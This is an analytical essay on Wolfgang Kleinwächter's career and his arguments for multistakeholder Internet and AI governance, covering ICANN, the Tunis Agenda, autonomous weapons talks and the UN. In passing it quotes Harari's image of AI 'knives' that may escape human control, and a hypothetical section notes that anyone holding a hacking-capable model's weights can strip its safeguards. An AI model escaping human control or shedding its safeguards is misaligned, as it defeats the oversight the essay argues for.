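# Wolfgang Kleinwächter on AI governance, the multistakeholder model and the United Nations

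## Kleinwächter's career and the multistakeholder model he defends

Wolfgang Kleinwächter is a German scholar of international communication and a professor emeritus at Aarhus University in Denmark. Since the 1990s he has worked on Internet governance, meaning the rules and institutions that keep the network running and shape how people use it. In recent years he has turned to the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), a term that governments and companies use widely but that still has no agreed definition. He thinks governments and companies should set the rules for AI together with engineers and civil society, as he believes they learned to do for the Internet, and that the United Nations is the natural place for them to talk.

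He makes this case in essays on CircleID, a website where people from the Internet industry publish commentary, and in regular reports for DENIC, the registry that runs Germany's .de domain. He also helped write the UN's definition of Internet governance and sat on the board of ICANN, the private non-profit body that coordinates Internet domain names and addresses. So he knows these institutions from the inside and has a stake in how well people think they work.

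Throughout his writing, Kleinwächter distinguishes between multilateral and multistakeholder policy-making. Policy-making is multilateral when governments decide among themselves. One example is the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. A Google lawyer spoke at the ceremony, but governments negotiated the text and bring it into force by ratifying it. Policy-making is multistakeholder when companies, the technical community and civil society take part alongside governments, as they do in ICANN. Governments advise ICANN through a committee, other groups have their own bodies, and together they can remove the board if it breaks the bylaws.

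### From Leipzig to the ICANN board

Kleinwächter studied communication, international law and international relations at the University of Leipzig, in what was then East Germany, and received his doctorate there in 1981, according to the biography that ICANN (2013) published when he joined its board. The VIAF library catalogue entry *Kleinwächter, Wolfgang* gives 1947 as his year of birth and lists early works such as *Neue internationale Informationsordnung und ideologischer Kampf* ("New international information order and ideological struggle"). The "new order" was a demand by developing countries for a fairer flow of news and information, and it became a Cold War dispute. The titles show that he was working on who should set international rules for information before most people had heard of the Internet, though they reveal little about what he argued.

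In May 1986 Leipzig hosted the first of a series of seminars with the University of Tampere in Finland on "confidence-building in the non-military field". Kleinwachter (1986) reported on that meeting in *International communication and confidence-building in Europe*. The third seminar took place in Leipzig in 1990, and Europe had changed so much by then that Kleinwächter and Nordenstreng (1991) titled the report they edited *International Security and Humanitarian Cooperation in the Reunited Europe*.

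German reunification ended many East German academic careers. Meyen and Wiedemann (2017), in *Journalism Professors in the German Democratic Republic*, report that the Saxon government closed Leipzig's journalism section in December 1990 and that all its full professors had to leave academia. Kleinwächter taught in a different unit, the Institute for International Studies, until 1991. According to ICANNWiki, he was then at Tampere and, from 1992 to 1994, at American University in Washington. He also held an international post throughout reunification, presiding from 1988 to 1998 over the law section of the International Association for Media and Communication Research, an organization where scholars from East and West had continued to meet during the Cold War.

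Kleinwächter has been involved in Internet governance since 1997, according to ICANN. He took part in the UN World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) as a civil society representative, and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed him to its Working Group on Internet Governance. From 2006 to 2010 he advised Nitin Desai, chair of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual open forum for discussing, but not negotiating, Internet policy. He also chaired the Council of Europe expert group that drafted a declaration of Internet governance principles, according to his IGF biography, *Kleinwaechter, Wolfgang*. Ministers adopted the declaration in 2011.

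Kleinwächter joined ICANN's board in November 2013, replacing a director who had resigned. Murphy (2013), in *Kleinwächter joins ICANN board*, called him a "rare insider appointment" because the nominating committee, which he had chaired a few years before, usually looked outside the organisation. When that term ended, he filled a second vacancy, which ICANN (2014) announced the following October, and he stayed until 2015. He was also special ambassador from 2014 to 2016 for the NETmundial Initiative, a follow-up to a 2014 conference in São Paulo that mattered a good deal to him.

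Perhaps his most lasting work is in teaching. In *20 Years of EuroSSIG*, a July 2026 interview on DENIC's blog, he recalls that diplomats kept asking him where they could study Internet governance, and he answered "nowhere". In 2006 he and other academics from the UN working group set up GigaNet, a research network that first met on the eve of the first IGF in Athens. A year later he launched the European Summer School on Internet Governance (EuroSSIG) in Meissen. About 500 people from 110 countries have attended. In one exercise, they play governments and other parties in a mock negotiation that often runs late into the night. About 30 schools around the world now follow a similar plan.

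DENIC has been the school's main sponsor from the start. It also publishes his quarterly reports, and the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's profile *Wolfgang Kleinwächter* lists him as a special adviser to the registry. A private registry has good reason to prefer the present system to one that governments run. This is no reason to dismiss the reports, but when Kleinwächter warns in them about growing government influence, he and DENIC have the same interest in the matter.

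### What governments agreed in Tunis

WSIS met in two rounds, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Kleinwächter recounted the negotiations at a workshop he moderated in May 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Workshop 11* (2025). By his account, the United States and China clashed in the Geneva round. The United States wanted the private sector to lead, while China argued that private-sector leadership had been good enough for a million users but that a billion would need governments. Delegates could not agree, so they referred the question to a working group, and Annan appointed members from business, the technical community and civil society as well as government officials. Kleinwächter calls it the first multistakeholder working group in the UN's history.

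The first task listed in the report of the Working Group on Internet Governance was to produce a working definition of Internet governance. Some of the group's 40 members wanted a narrow one that covered domain names, addresses and protocols. Others wanted to include cybersecurity, the digital economy and human rights. The broad version won, as Kleinwächter recounts in *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*, a CircleID essay of May 2026, and governments adopted it as paragraph 34 of the WSIS Tunis Agenda. Under this definition, governments, companies and civil society, "in their respective roles", develop and apply "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes" that shape the Internet's "evolution and use".

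Kleinwächter finds three elements in this definition and wants to apply all three to AI. The first is that all the groups take part. The second is that they share principles and decision-making procedures, which he connects with a habit of sharing that he traces to the Internet's first days. The third is a holistic approach that treats technical and political questions together. The definition plainly contains the first two. His reading of the third depends on the words "evolution and use", but the neighbouring paragraphs support it. Paragraph 35 states that managing the Internet involves both technical and public policy issues, and paragraph 58 adds security and development to naming and addressing.

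The Tunis document was a compromise that both camps can cite, and other parts of it support his position less. Paragraph 29 calls for international management of the Internet to be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", with the other groups fully involved. Paragraph 37 recommends a multistakeholder approach only "as far as possible".

### A method more than a model

Kleinwächter has a fairly modest idea of the multistakeholder model he defends. In *Multistakeholderism and Its Discontents* (CircleID, December 2024), Alexander Klimburg of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies credits him with the view that the working group revealed less a "model" than a "methodology" for getting different groups to collaborate. If that is right, nobody has to copy ICANN's committees to use it, and governments can have a small role in running domain names and a large one in fighting cybercrime. The drawback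 of this flexibility is that when a process fails, a defender can always say that someone applied the method badly.

Security is a hard test for the multistakeholder model, because states guard it more closely than almost anything else. Kleinwächter was a member of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials, academics and technical experts that proposed rules of conduct for states and others. It launched its final report, *Advancing Cyberstability*, at the Paris Peace Forum in 2019, an event he covered in one of the essays on his CircleID author page, *Wolfgang Kleinwächter*. Its best-known norm protects the "public core" of the Internet. Under this norm, neither states nor anyone else should intentionally and substantially damage the general availability or integrity of the systems on which the whole network depends, such as routing, domain names and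 addresses, and the cables that carry traffic. The commission had no means of making states comply. Klimburg, who directed its secretariat, claims that work of this kind at least made diplomats more used to the word "multistakeholder".

Kleinwächter cites ICANN as proof that the multistakeholder model can also handle operations. In October 2016 the US government gave up its oversight of the Internet's central naming and numbering functions, and in his view the technical community has handled daily operations since then without serious risk. "Never change a winning team," he writes in *Internet Governance Outlook 2026*, on CircleID. ICANN's record is decent evidence that the model works for a narrow job in which the parties have strong reasons to agree, since everyone loses if two computers claim the same address. It is much weaker evidence that the model can settle disputes in which one side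 gains by holding out. Not all the model's supporters admire ICANN as much as he does. Klimburg writes that it "recently has struggled badly", and complains that its New York office told the Internet community to reach the UN through national governments.

AFRINIC, the registry that allocates Internet addresses in Africa, has been a harder test of the multistakeholder model. Litigation had left it without a working board, and Smart Africa, an alliance of African states, proposed a Council of African Internet Governance. Critics saw this as the start of a government takeover. ICANN opened a review of its criteria for recognising regional registries and held a public discussion with the groups concerned. Its chief executive wrote that ICANN had not endorsed the council in advance, and that it was unclear whether the plan met the existing criteria. In January 2026, Kleinwächter wrote that the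 system had passed this stress test "so far" and that AFRINIC needed no "external governmental help". He predicted that the existing process "can help to find sustainable solutions", but did not claim that the crisis was resolved.

### Capture, authority and "respective roles"

These critics object to the model in general and do not single out Kleinwächter. Karl Auerbach, an Internet technologist, replied to Klimburg's essay that "stakeholderism" is a nice word for oligarchy. He argued that someone who owns a business and some intellectual property can sit in several stakeholder groups at once, while most people have no seat at all. He compared it to a national legislature open only to chief executives, university presidents and the heads of political funding groups. Klimburg answered that votes are not the only source of legitimacy, and that in practice nobody reaches the top level without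 first doing the dull work lower down. That requirement may keep out the idle, but it also favours whoever can pay people to do the work. CircleID's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* (2024) makes a related point about countries: small and developing ones cannot afford to send people to forums that neglect their most pressing concerns.

Milton Mueller, a veteran scholar of ICANN who has taught at Kleinwächter's summer school, worries about states. In the passages that Klimburg quotes, Mueller wants to drop the word "multistakeholder" and speak of self-governance, because the rhetoric draws Internet institutions into UN processes where their autonomy "is being eroded". Klimburg replies that the UN talks go ahead whether or not engineers attend. He notes that the Red Cross attends wherever diplomats discuss the laws of war, including at meetings it dislikes.

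Mueller's fear has some basis. At the 2025 workshop, a former board member of Brazil's Internet steering committee, a well-known multistakeholder body, reported a proposal in parliament to put the committee under the national telecommunications agency. Several governments have also pressed for a separate government track at the IGF. An expert meeting in New York in April 2026 recommended a looser "Government Dialogue" instead. According to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), the reason for caution is that a separate track could in time turn the forum into an intergovernmental organisation with a mandate to negotiate.

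Joanna Kulesza, a law professor in Lodz, argues in *Internet Governance in 2026*, on CircleID, that the IGF's new permanent status "has not translated into authority". She says governments now make the rules that count through security policy, criminal law and trade agreements, while the IGF only hosts discussions. Kleinwächter quotes her essay in his 2026 outlook, apparently with approval, and concedes that a bigger role for governments is "nearly unavoidable".

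Those who want a stronger forum point out that the Tunis Agenda already allows the IGF to make policy recommendations. Opponents usually object that people stop speaking openly when they must negotiate a text. The New York experts tried to satisfy both sides by asking for "more actionable and policy-relevant outputs" from a body that still would not negotiate. Kulesza's point is therefore accurate as a description, but whether it describes a defect depends on what one wants from the IGF, because governments that dislike one another can meet more easily when nothing said there binds them.

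The most awkward objection for Kleinwächter comes from the Tunis Agenda, a text he helped to write. Paragraph 34 refers to each group's "respective roles", which paragraph 35 defines. Authority over Internet-related public policy is "the sovereign right of States". The private sector has an important role in technical and economic matters, and civil society has an important role "especially at community level". On this reading, the other groups may run the Internet's operations and offer advice, but governments decide political questions. A government that consults the other groups briefly and then ignores their advice can fairly claim to be following the Tunis Agenda.

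### Shared decisions and the São Paulo guidelines

Kleinwächter advocates "shared decision making", a phrase he used as the title of his chapter in *The Working Group on Internet Governance*, the collection Drake edited for the group's tenth anniversary in 2015. In the 2026 outlook he calls for new models of shared decision making "as agreed in the Tunis Agenda of 2005". This is a generous reading, because the governments at Tunis agreed to shared decision-making *procedures*, which cover how to reach a decision but leave open who takes it. His case is stronger when he treats shared decision making as something still to be built.

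Kleinwächter says the multistakeholder model has developed in stages. The Tunis summit defined it but set out no principles. Around ten sets of principles followed, including the Council of Europe's, but each was either regional or written by a single group. The 2014 NETmundial conference in São Paulo then produced a global set that all the groups helped write. Nobody had settled the procedures, however. He told the workshop that everyone praised the approach, but some took it to mean that governments consult and then decide.

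A second conference, NETmundial+10, took up that problem in April 2024. Its organisers received 154 written contributions and heard from more than 800 participants, according to the conference's *Preliminary Outcome* (2024). The *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* it produced set out twelve steps for running a process, from defining the issue and working out whom it affects, through sharing information and drafting, to decisions and accountability. The guidelines are also meant to help identify processes that are multistakeholder "only by their name" and to inspire multilateral talks.

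At the 2025 workshop, Jordan Carter said that "three-minute interventions at a microphone" were no way to engage people, and Valeria Betancourt wanted organisers to show how they had used each contribution. The guidelines would improve on ordinary consultation in both respects, and a civil society group could use them to shame a government that skips them. Switzerland has begun to assess its national IGF against them. But NETmundial+10 (2024) describes its own statement as non-binding, and the UN's member states only took note of the guidelines in their December 2025 review of WSIS. Paragraph 35 has not changed since 2005, so a government that accepts all twelve steps would still make the final decision on public policy, although it would have to explain that decision better.

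Bruna Santos, who served on the conference's executive committee, also warned that consensus can silence the weaker side where power is unequal. Participants disagreed about how widely to apply the method. Marília Maciel, a digital trade specialist, said that much of digital policy is now written by well-meaning trade officials who have never heard of multistakeholder participation, so she wanted to bring the guidelines to them. Jacques Beglinger, a former secretary of the Swiss IGF, wanted to prove first that the guidelines work for the Internet. He warned that pushing them into every field too early would make them "a bone of contention" everywhere.

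## Why Kleinwächter wants AI governance to build on Internet governance

A UN consultation in April 2026 gave Kleinwächter a chance to bring the multistakeholder method to AI. The consultation was on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new annual UN meeting of governments and other groups. In a written statement submitted on 23 April, he argued that people who write rules for AI should start from what others learned by governing the Internet. He later included the statement in his May 2026 CircleID essay.

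### From a shared history to a shared definition

Kleinwächter opens the essay by calling AI a "child of the information revolution". He traces that revolution from the computers of the 1940s through communication satellites to the Internet, and writes that without the Internet there would be no AI. The debates on AI and Internet governance also overlap. The IGF has had AI on its agenda since the mid-2010s, and by his count nearly half the sessions at its 2025 meeting in Norway dealt with the subject.

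This is mostly right about today's systems. Companies trained their language models largely on text from the web, and most people reach those models through a browser or an app. But a shared origin is a weak reason to govern AI and the Internet by the same rules. The Internet also depends on electricity, and that doesn't mean ICANN should work like an electricity regulator. The history mainly supports the smaller claim that people in Internet governance have argued about AI for a decade and may have something useful to offer.

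Kleinwächter next argues that "AI governance" has no agreed definition. He remembers the same confusion about "Internet governance" before 2005. Since then, he writes, the terms cyber governance, data governance and governance of the Internet of Things have appeared, as each new digital problem raised the question of how to govern it. He would like governments to agree on a definition of AI governance, as they did for Internet governance at Tunis.

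In his DENIC report for the second quarter of 2026, Kleinwächter observes that many people take AI governance to mean regulation. This gives a government that dislikes regulation, such as the Trump administration, a reason to reject AI governance altogether. The Tunis definition covers norms and programmes as well as rules. Under a similar definition for AI, a voluntary standard or a joint testing programme would also count as governance, and a government could support either without accepting new laws.

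He suggests leaving the work to "the panel", apparently the UN AI Panel. This is an odd choice, because that panel's job is to assess scientific evidence about AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its members could propose a clear definition, but governments would surely reopen it, because the wording affects who gets a say.

Kleinwächter then applies to AI the three elements he finds in the Tunis definition: participation by all groups, sharing, and a holistic approach. He writes that no group can manage the future of AI alone, and that if one tried to dictate the rules, the result could be "subordination, exploitation and political tyranny". He takes sharing to mean openness, including open source software, open data, transparency and bottom-up policy-making. A holistic approach would cover legal, economic, cultural, ethical and social questions as well as technical ones. He concludes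 that AI governance does not need a new model, though the existing one "has to be enhanced and improved".

Others from the Internet world had made a similar case earlier. On the day the first AI summit opened at Bletchley Park, Komaitis (2023) argued in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance* that AI governance should take three lessons from Internet governance. It should bring many kinds of participants together, include developing countries from the start, and give civil society a voice.

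Most of this advice would be sensible even if the Internet had never existed. If no single group has the knowledge or authority to manage AI, that is reason enough to involve several. Kleinwächter uses the Internet as proof that such an arrangement can work, and how well it supports his case depends largely on whether the conditions that made it work there also hold for AI.

### Higher risks and more autonomy

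Kleinwächter himself names two ways in which AI differs from the Internet, and both are large.

Kleinwächter argues that AI's risks are higher than the Internet's were, and that they are political. Twenty-five years ago, he writes, people saw the Internet mainly as an opportunity, and its risks mainly concerned the technical security of networks. He borrows an image from the writer Yuval Noah Harari, who spoke at Davos in January 2026. People can use an ordinary knife for good or ill, but AI is a knife that can make other knives, and those may escape human control. He also borrows a comparison with cars from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher. A driver without brakes is in trouble on a hill, and a driver without a steering wheel is in worse trouble. Governments regulate both parts, so Kleinwächter concludes that AI needs rules "much more than Internet Governance" does.

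The car comparison implies a larger role for governments than Kleinwächter spells out. Manufacturers help to write safety standards for cars, but a public authority makes the standards binding and can keep an unsafe car off the road. If AI needs brakes in this sense, someone, usually a government, must have the power to stop a company from releasing a model. Engineers and civil society could still shape the standard, but the result would look a lot like the arrangement Kleinwächter has complained about, in which governments consult and then decide.

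He also weakens some of his best evidence by describing the Internet's daily operation as low-risk. If low stakes helped ICANN succeed, its record does little to support using the same approach where the stakes are high.

The other difference is autonomy. Kleinwächter writes that an institution always managed the communication behind every server, registry and registrar, even where software automated some steps. AI systems can act with much less supervision. His example is a weapon that recognises a person's face and decides to kill them. He wants a "human in the loop" for such decisions, meaning a person must approve the action before the machine takes it.

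### Mok's objection and the second camp

Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford University and an ICANN community veteran, had already rejected the comparison by early March 2026. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, he was answering the writer Chris McElroy, but his objection also applies to Kleinwächter.

Mok thinks Internet governance succeeded through a rare coincidence. The network was becoming commercial, the US government wanted to hand over the administration of names and addresses, and engineers such as Vint Cerf and Jon Postel had the ideas and the standing to build institutions. It also helped that a domain name must lead to the same place everywhere, so somebody has to keep one coordinated set of records. Companies can charge for each name, and ICANN receives some of the money, which it can spend on the open participation its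 model requires.

People then wanted "one world, one Internet", but Mok asks whether any sane person now wants "one world, one AI". Most users and governments would rather have more competitors to choose from. He adds that many people associate "Internet sovereignty" with shutdowns, whereas most countries see AI sovereignty as a way to protect their autonomy, languages and cultures.

People cooperated on Internet governance because a country with an incompatible system of domain names would only cut off its own citizens. A company that ignores common safety rules for AI suffers no such penalty and may even reach the market sooner.

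Mok also separates open standards from open models. An open standard is a published specification that anyone can follow when building a product. One example is the set of rules browsers and servers use to exchange web pages. An open-weight model is a finished system, and anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A company can connect a closed model to other software through open standards, and publishing a model's weights does not make it work with anything else. Kleinwächter blurs this distinction when he moves from the sharing in the Internet's "DNA" to open source AI. The Tunis definition does not support this step, because it does not include software among the things that are shared.

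Kleinwächter acknowledges a version of the first objection in the DENIC report, where he describes two camps. People with roots in the Internet community hold roughly the view in his own statement, including the remark about the wheel. People from business, technology companies, computer science and mathematics tend to see AI governance as a new problem that needs new principles. In their view, AI's critical resources are data and algorithms, which are nothing like domain names and by their nature cannot be coordinated globally.

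The AI and Internet governance communities have little contact with each other. Kleinwächter writes that the only Internet expert on the 40-member UN AI Panel is its co-chair Maria Ressa, who used to co-chair the IGF's leadership panel. Mok has the same impression and says many people in AI have never heard of ICANN.

Kleinwächter reports the second camp's view without arguing against it, but he has a decent reply available. The broad Tunis definition covers fields such as cybersecurity, which also have no central set of records to coordinate, and governments still agreed that every group should help govern them. AI's lack of an equivalent to the domain name system therefore doesn't defeat his argument. But governments now make the rules that matter in several of these wider fields, as Kulesza pointed out, and this weakens the reply.

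He doesn't say what would keep a powerful company or state inside a common system, or who would pay for everyone else to take part. The second camp may give up on coordination too quickly. AI developers also need advanced chips, which are physical, scarce and made by few suppliers, so somebody could coordinate access to them. But the governments and companies that control the supply have little reason to share it with civil society.

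Mok and Kleinwächter have similar goals. Mok also wants bottom-up decisions and less power for governments and big companies, and complains that AI governance has neither. But he expects the route to be different and harder. He says ICANN included civil society from the beginning, while companies and governments are already in charge of AI.

### A hard case: publishing the weights of a model that can hack

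Suppose a company trains a model that can find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks. Two of Kleinwächter's principles, sharing and the risk-based approach, favor opposite answers on whether the company should publish the weights. He does not discuss this case in the April statement, so this analysis is not his.

The principle of sharing favours publishing the model. Outside researchers could examine it themselves instead of trusting its maker. A hospital or ministry in a poor country could use it to search its own software for flaws without sending the code to a foreign company. Openness in general also has powerful supporters. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi argued that when developers share code, "millions of young minds" can make it safer, and the Chinese government backed open source development in a white paper that June.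 Kleinwächter quotes Modi and summarises the white paper in the DENIC report, though neither argument was about models that can hack.

The risk-based approach favours keeping the weights private. Anyone who has them can run the model in secret and remove the safeguards its maker trained into it. Attackers need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to find the flaws, repair them and get the repairs installed on a great many machines. A company that wrongly withholds a model can still publish it later, but it cannot recall weights it has published. That should be reason enough to withhold them, at least until defenders have had time to use the model to find and repair flaws.

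In the meantime, the company could share in other ways. It could publish its test results, report flaws to the people who maintain the software, and give supervised access to security teams, including teams from poorer countries. This is arguably closer to the Tunis definition than open weights would be.

Holding back the weights still leaves open who decides on publication and access. If the company keeps them, it also chooses which governments and customers get the strongest tool, and Kleinwächter warns against this kind of control by one group. A multistakeholder body could set the threshold for publication and the terms of access. But it would have to bind developers everywhere, because a single company could undo the others' restraint by publishing a similar model. If competitors are close behind, holding back the weights only delays such a release, but defenders need that time to repair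 their systems.

Kleinwächter has noticed that AI models with strong hacking ability can change a government's views. He writes that disputes over one such model, Anthropic's Mythos, helped to produce "more nuanced positions" in the United States, and he cites a June 2026 executive order on AI innovation and security.

### Autonomous weapons and human control

Kleinwächter's point about autonomy applies to diplomacy on autonomous weapons, a subject he was working on well before the April statement. In June 2025 he moderated an IGF session, summarised in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), and remarked that military uses had become increasingly relevant to Internet governance over two decades. Cerf pointed out there that computers had been used for weapons from the start, since the early American computer ENIAC did ballistic calculations.

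That summer both men signed the Potsdam Call, which the Pulaski Foundation's *The Potsdam Call on Autonomous Weapon Systems* dates to 4 August 2025. Kleinwächter published the text in CircleID's *Learning from History* (2025). Members of the Leibniz Society of Sciences in Germany started the initiative, and 34 people from 21 countries signed, including Kleinwächter's former co-editor Kaarle Nordenstreng. They were inspired by the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists urged leaders to prevent nuclear war, and sent the call to the UN Secretary-General and the president of the General Assembly.

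The signatories accept that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, allow targeted strikes. They fear that governments will use force more readily once machines make life-and-death decisions, and that armies will deploy such machines on a huge scale. They ask leaders to keep these decisions in human hands, and they point to the disarmament agreements of the 1960s and 1970s as proof that enemies can negotiate. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, while whether a drone waits for a person's approval may depend on software that no outsider can see. The signatories don't define human control or propose a way to check it.

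Diplomats have mostly discussed a two-tier approach to autonomous weapons. Kleinwächter explains in his CircleID outlook for 2026 that states would ban weapons outside human control, as they do chemical and biological weapons, and would apply the laws of war to weapons under human control.

This is looser than requiring a human in the loop. For example, a crew might switch on an air defence system for one hour, in one area, against incoming missiles only. Nobody approves each shot, but many people would still say that humans control the system. A two-tier treaty could allow this use within limits, while a strict human-in-the-loop rule would forbid it. Kleinwächter's example is a weapon that picks out a human being, so he may mean the strict rule to cover only attacks on people. Even then, approval can mean little, because an officer with three seconds to check a machine's suggestion may simply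 press the button.

Kleinwächter overstates the case when he describes the two-tier approach as something the talks have already agreed. In its 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the UN General Assembly only noted the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty along these lines. It stressed "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force", which is weaker than requiring a human in the loop. It also asked the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, to finish a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

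The Assembly adopted this resolution and two related ones on 1 December 2025. The figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

| Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 118 | 9 | 44 |

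The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against all three resolutions, and China abstained on autonomous weapons. Britain and France also voted against the nuclear resolution, which demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems. Kleinwächter counts China among the opponents of that resolution, but it is not one of the nine countries on the UN's list. The nuclear resolution was the closest of the three to his own demand, and it won the fewest votes. Four of the five permanent members of the Security Council voted against it, though this does not prove that they want to hand nuclear weapons to a machine, since governments reject resolutions for many reasons.

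Pressure for a treaty grew during 2026. In August the UN and the Red Cross stepped up their joint call for bans and restrictions, according to Fortune's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026). Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that in October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

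The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva in November. Early on the 21st, after talks had run past their deadline, they agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on autonomous weapons over the next two years, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The convention works by full consensus, so any state could have blocked the decision.

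That rule shaped the wording. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a critical account of the last night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text in which states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The delegates left open whether the instrument will be legally binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, still expects the drafters to work out which weapons the laws of war forbid and which states can regulate. His description of the task keeps the two-tier idea, although the agreed text no longer states it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

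In January Kleinwächter complained that the talks had been "moving in circles" for years. The outcome in Geneva makes that partly out of date, because experts who had been collecting elements for an instrument must now draft one within two years. Yet the General Assembly had looked forward to "future negotiations", and less than a year later the parties could not agree to use the word "negotiations". Russia and the United States can also block the final text, so the experts may spend the two years discussing a draft without agreeing on it.

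Kleinwächter leaves a relevant lesson from Internet governance out of the April statement. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the network's technical standards, works by "rough consensus". The chair of a group has to make sure that members deal with serious objections, but a lone holdout cannot stop the work. Engineers accept this partly because nobody has to adopt the resulting standard. Governments are unlikely to accept the same rule for their own weapons. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. They could write one without Russia and the United States, as other governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, but it would not bind the two countries that fought hardest over the wording in Geneva.

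## The case for the United Nations as the place to discuss AI

Kleinwächter thinks the world should discuss AI at the UN, even though two governments held up more than a hundred others in the weapons talks and he has seen UN diplomacy stall many times before. In his May 2026 CircleID essay, he argues that AI is a universal problem and that the UN, "with all its weaknesses", is the most universal political body, which makes it the natural venue.

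The claim that countries should discuss AI at the UN is modest and fairly strong. Most countries will be affected by AI systems that foreign companies build. Few can influence those companies or the governments that regulate them, but they at least have a seat at the UN.

The argument is weaker as a claim about where to make rules. Only a few countries have companies that train the most capable models, so a rule that those few accept could have more effect than one that everybody else accepts. The UN's membership is also universal only for states. Kenya has a vote in the General Assembly, while an AI company or an association of engineers takes part only as far as governments let it. Kleinwächter wants decisions at the UN to be shared, but the UN's own rules make that difficult.

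The UN also has more than one venue for discussing AI. On 2 July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, announced an AI for Good Global Commission under Rwanda's president Paul Kagame and the software billionaire Marc Benioff. In DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), Kleinwächter complains that the commission promises a multistakeholder approach but has no civil society members. He adds that nobody has explained how it relates to the UN AI Panel, which published its first report the day before the announcement.

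### Two Cold War failures and a success

Kleinwächter looks at how the UN handled earlier disputes over information. In 1946 the first General Assembly called freedom of information "a fundamental human right" and convened a conference on it, which met in Geneva in the spring of 1948. He writes that the conference failed because the early Cold War blocked any universal agreement. This is slightly harsh, since delegates drafted three conventions and one came into force in 1962. It gives governments a way to answer false news reports about them. But few states joined it, and the general treaty on freedom of information was never adopted.

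Kleinwächter's other example of failure is the New World Information and Communication Order, a project of developing countries that he had written about in East Germany. Communication satellites revived the UN's interest in information in the 1970s, but the debate became a fight between supporters of the free flow of information and those they accused of wanting to control the media. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's culture and education agency, at the end of 1984. Kleinwächter dates the project's end to a UNESCO conference in Windhoek on 3 May 1991.

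Kleinwächter cites the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) as a success. By the late 1990s, he writes, many governments believed that globalisation would end zero-sum games, in which one side can gain only what another loses. They expected everyone to benefit from the Internet and were willing to let other groups help shape it. This optimism led to the Geneva declaration of 2003 and the Tunis definition of Internet governance in 2005.

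In the same essay, Kleinwächter writes that zero-sum games between the big powers are back. If the political climate decides the outcome, the UN's work on AI can be expected to fail as the 1948 conference did. He doesn't draw this conclusion himself, and says only that the new discussion starts in a fragile environment.

Three cases are too few to settle the matter, and they differ in more than the political climate. The 1948 delegates wanted binding conventions about what journalists may do, a subject on which communist and liberal governments disagreed sharply. WSIS was much less demanding. It produced declarations, a definition and a discussion forum, and left unresolved the hardest question about the Internet, who should oversee domain names. A process that demands little of governments may succeed in a political climate that would prevent them from agreeing on a treaty.

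Rivals can also agree on demanding rules when they fear the same thing, as they did in the Cold War disarmament agreements that the Potsdam Call cites. So the prospects for agreement on AI probably vary by subject. The United States and China both lose if a terrorist group uses AI to make a pathogen, and they could agree on precautions without trusting each other much. But they can't both have the leading AI industry, wherever they hold the talks.

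### From digital cooperation to the Global Digital Compact

Kleinwächter wrote about the UN's digital initiatives as they happened, and his CircleID author page shows how his tone changed from one to the next. In 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation, chaired by Melinda Gates and Alibaba founder Jack Ma. Before it first met in person that September, Kleinwächter asked in a title whether it would be "Reinventing the Wheel or Innovating Internet Policy Making". When the panel reported in 2019, he wrote, without judging the report, that an old question was back on the agenda: whether the different groups could find a reasonable arrangement that kept the Internet free, open and safe.

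He was more positive about the follow-up. Participants at the IGF in Berlin debated the panel's five groups of recommendations, and Guterres used them to prepare a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. Kleinwächter called the Roadmap "another milestone" before he had seen it. After it was published in June 2020, he credited Guterres, again in a title, with "Creative Navigating in Stormy Cyberwaters". Much of his introduction is about the pandemic, which had moved offices, schools and shops online within months of Guterres announcing the plan.

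Kleinwächter criticized the talks on the Global Digital Compact (GDC), the non-binding agreement on digital policy that governments adopted in September 2024. The last round of consultations began in New York on 12 and 13 February of that year. About 50 governments and 50 other speakers each gave a prepared three-minute statement, and no speaker had to answer another. "It was not really a dialog," he wrote. Companies and civil society groups took part, but nobody could tell from the event whether they had changed anyone's mind.

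He judged the Compact more favorably than the process that produced it. In an essay late in 2024, he listed the Compact, the convention against cybercrime and a new system for reporting cyberattacks as three agreements that governments had reached despite their disagreements. According to CircleID's summary of the essay, vague wording may limit what the agreements achieve.

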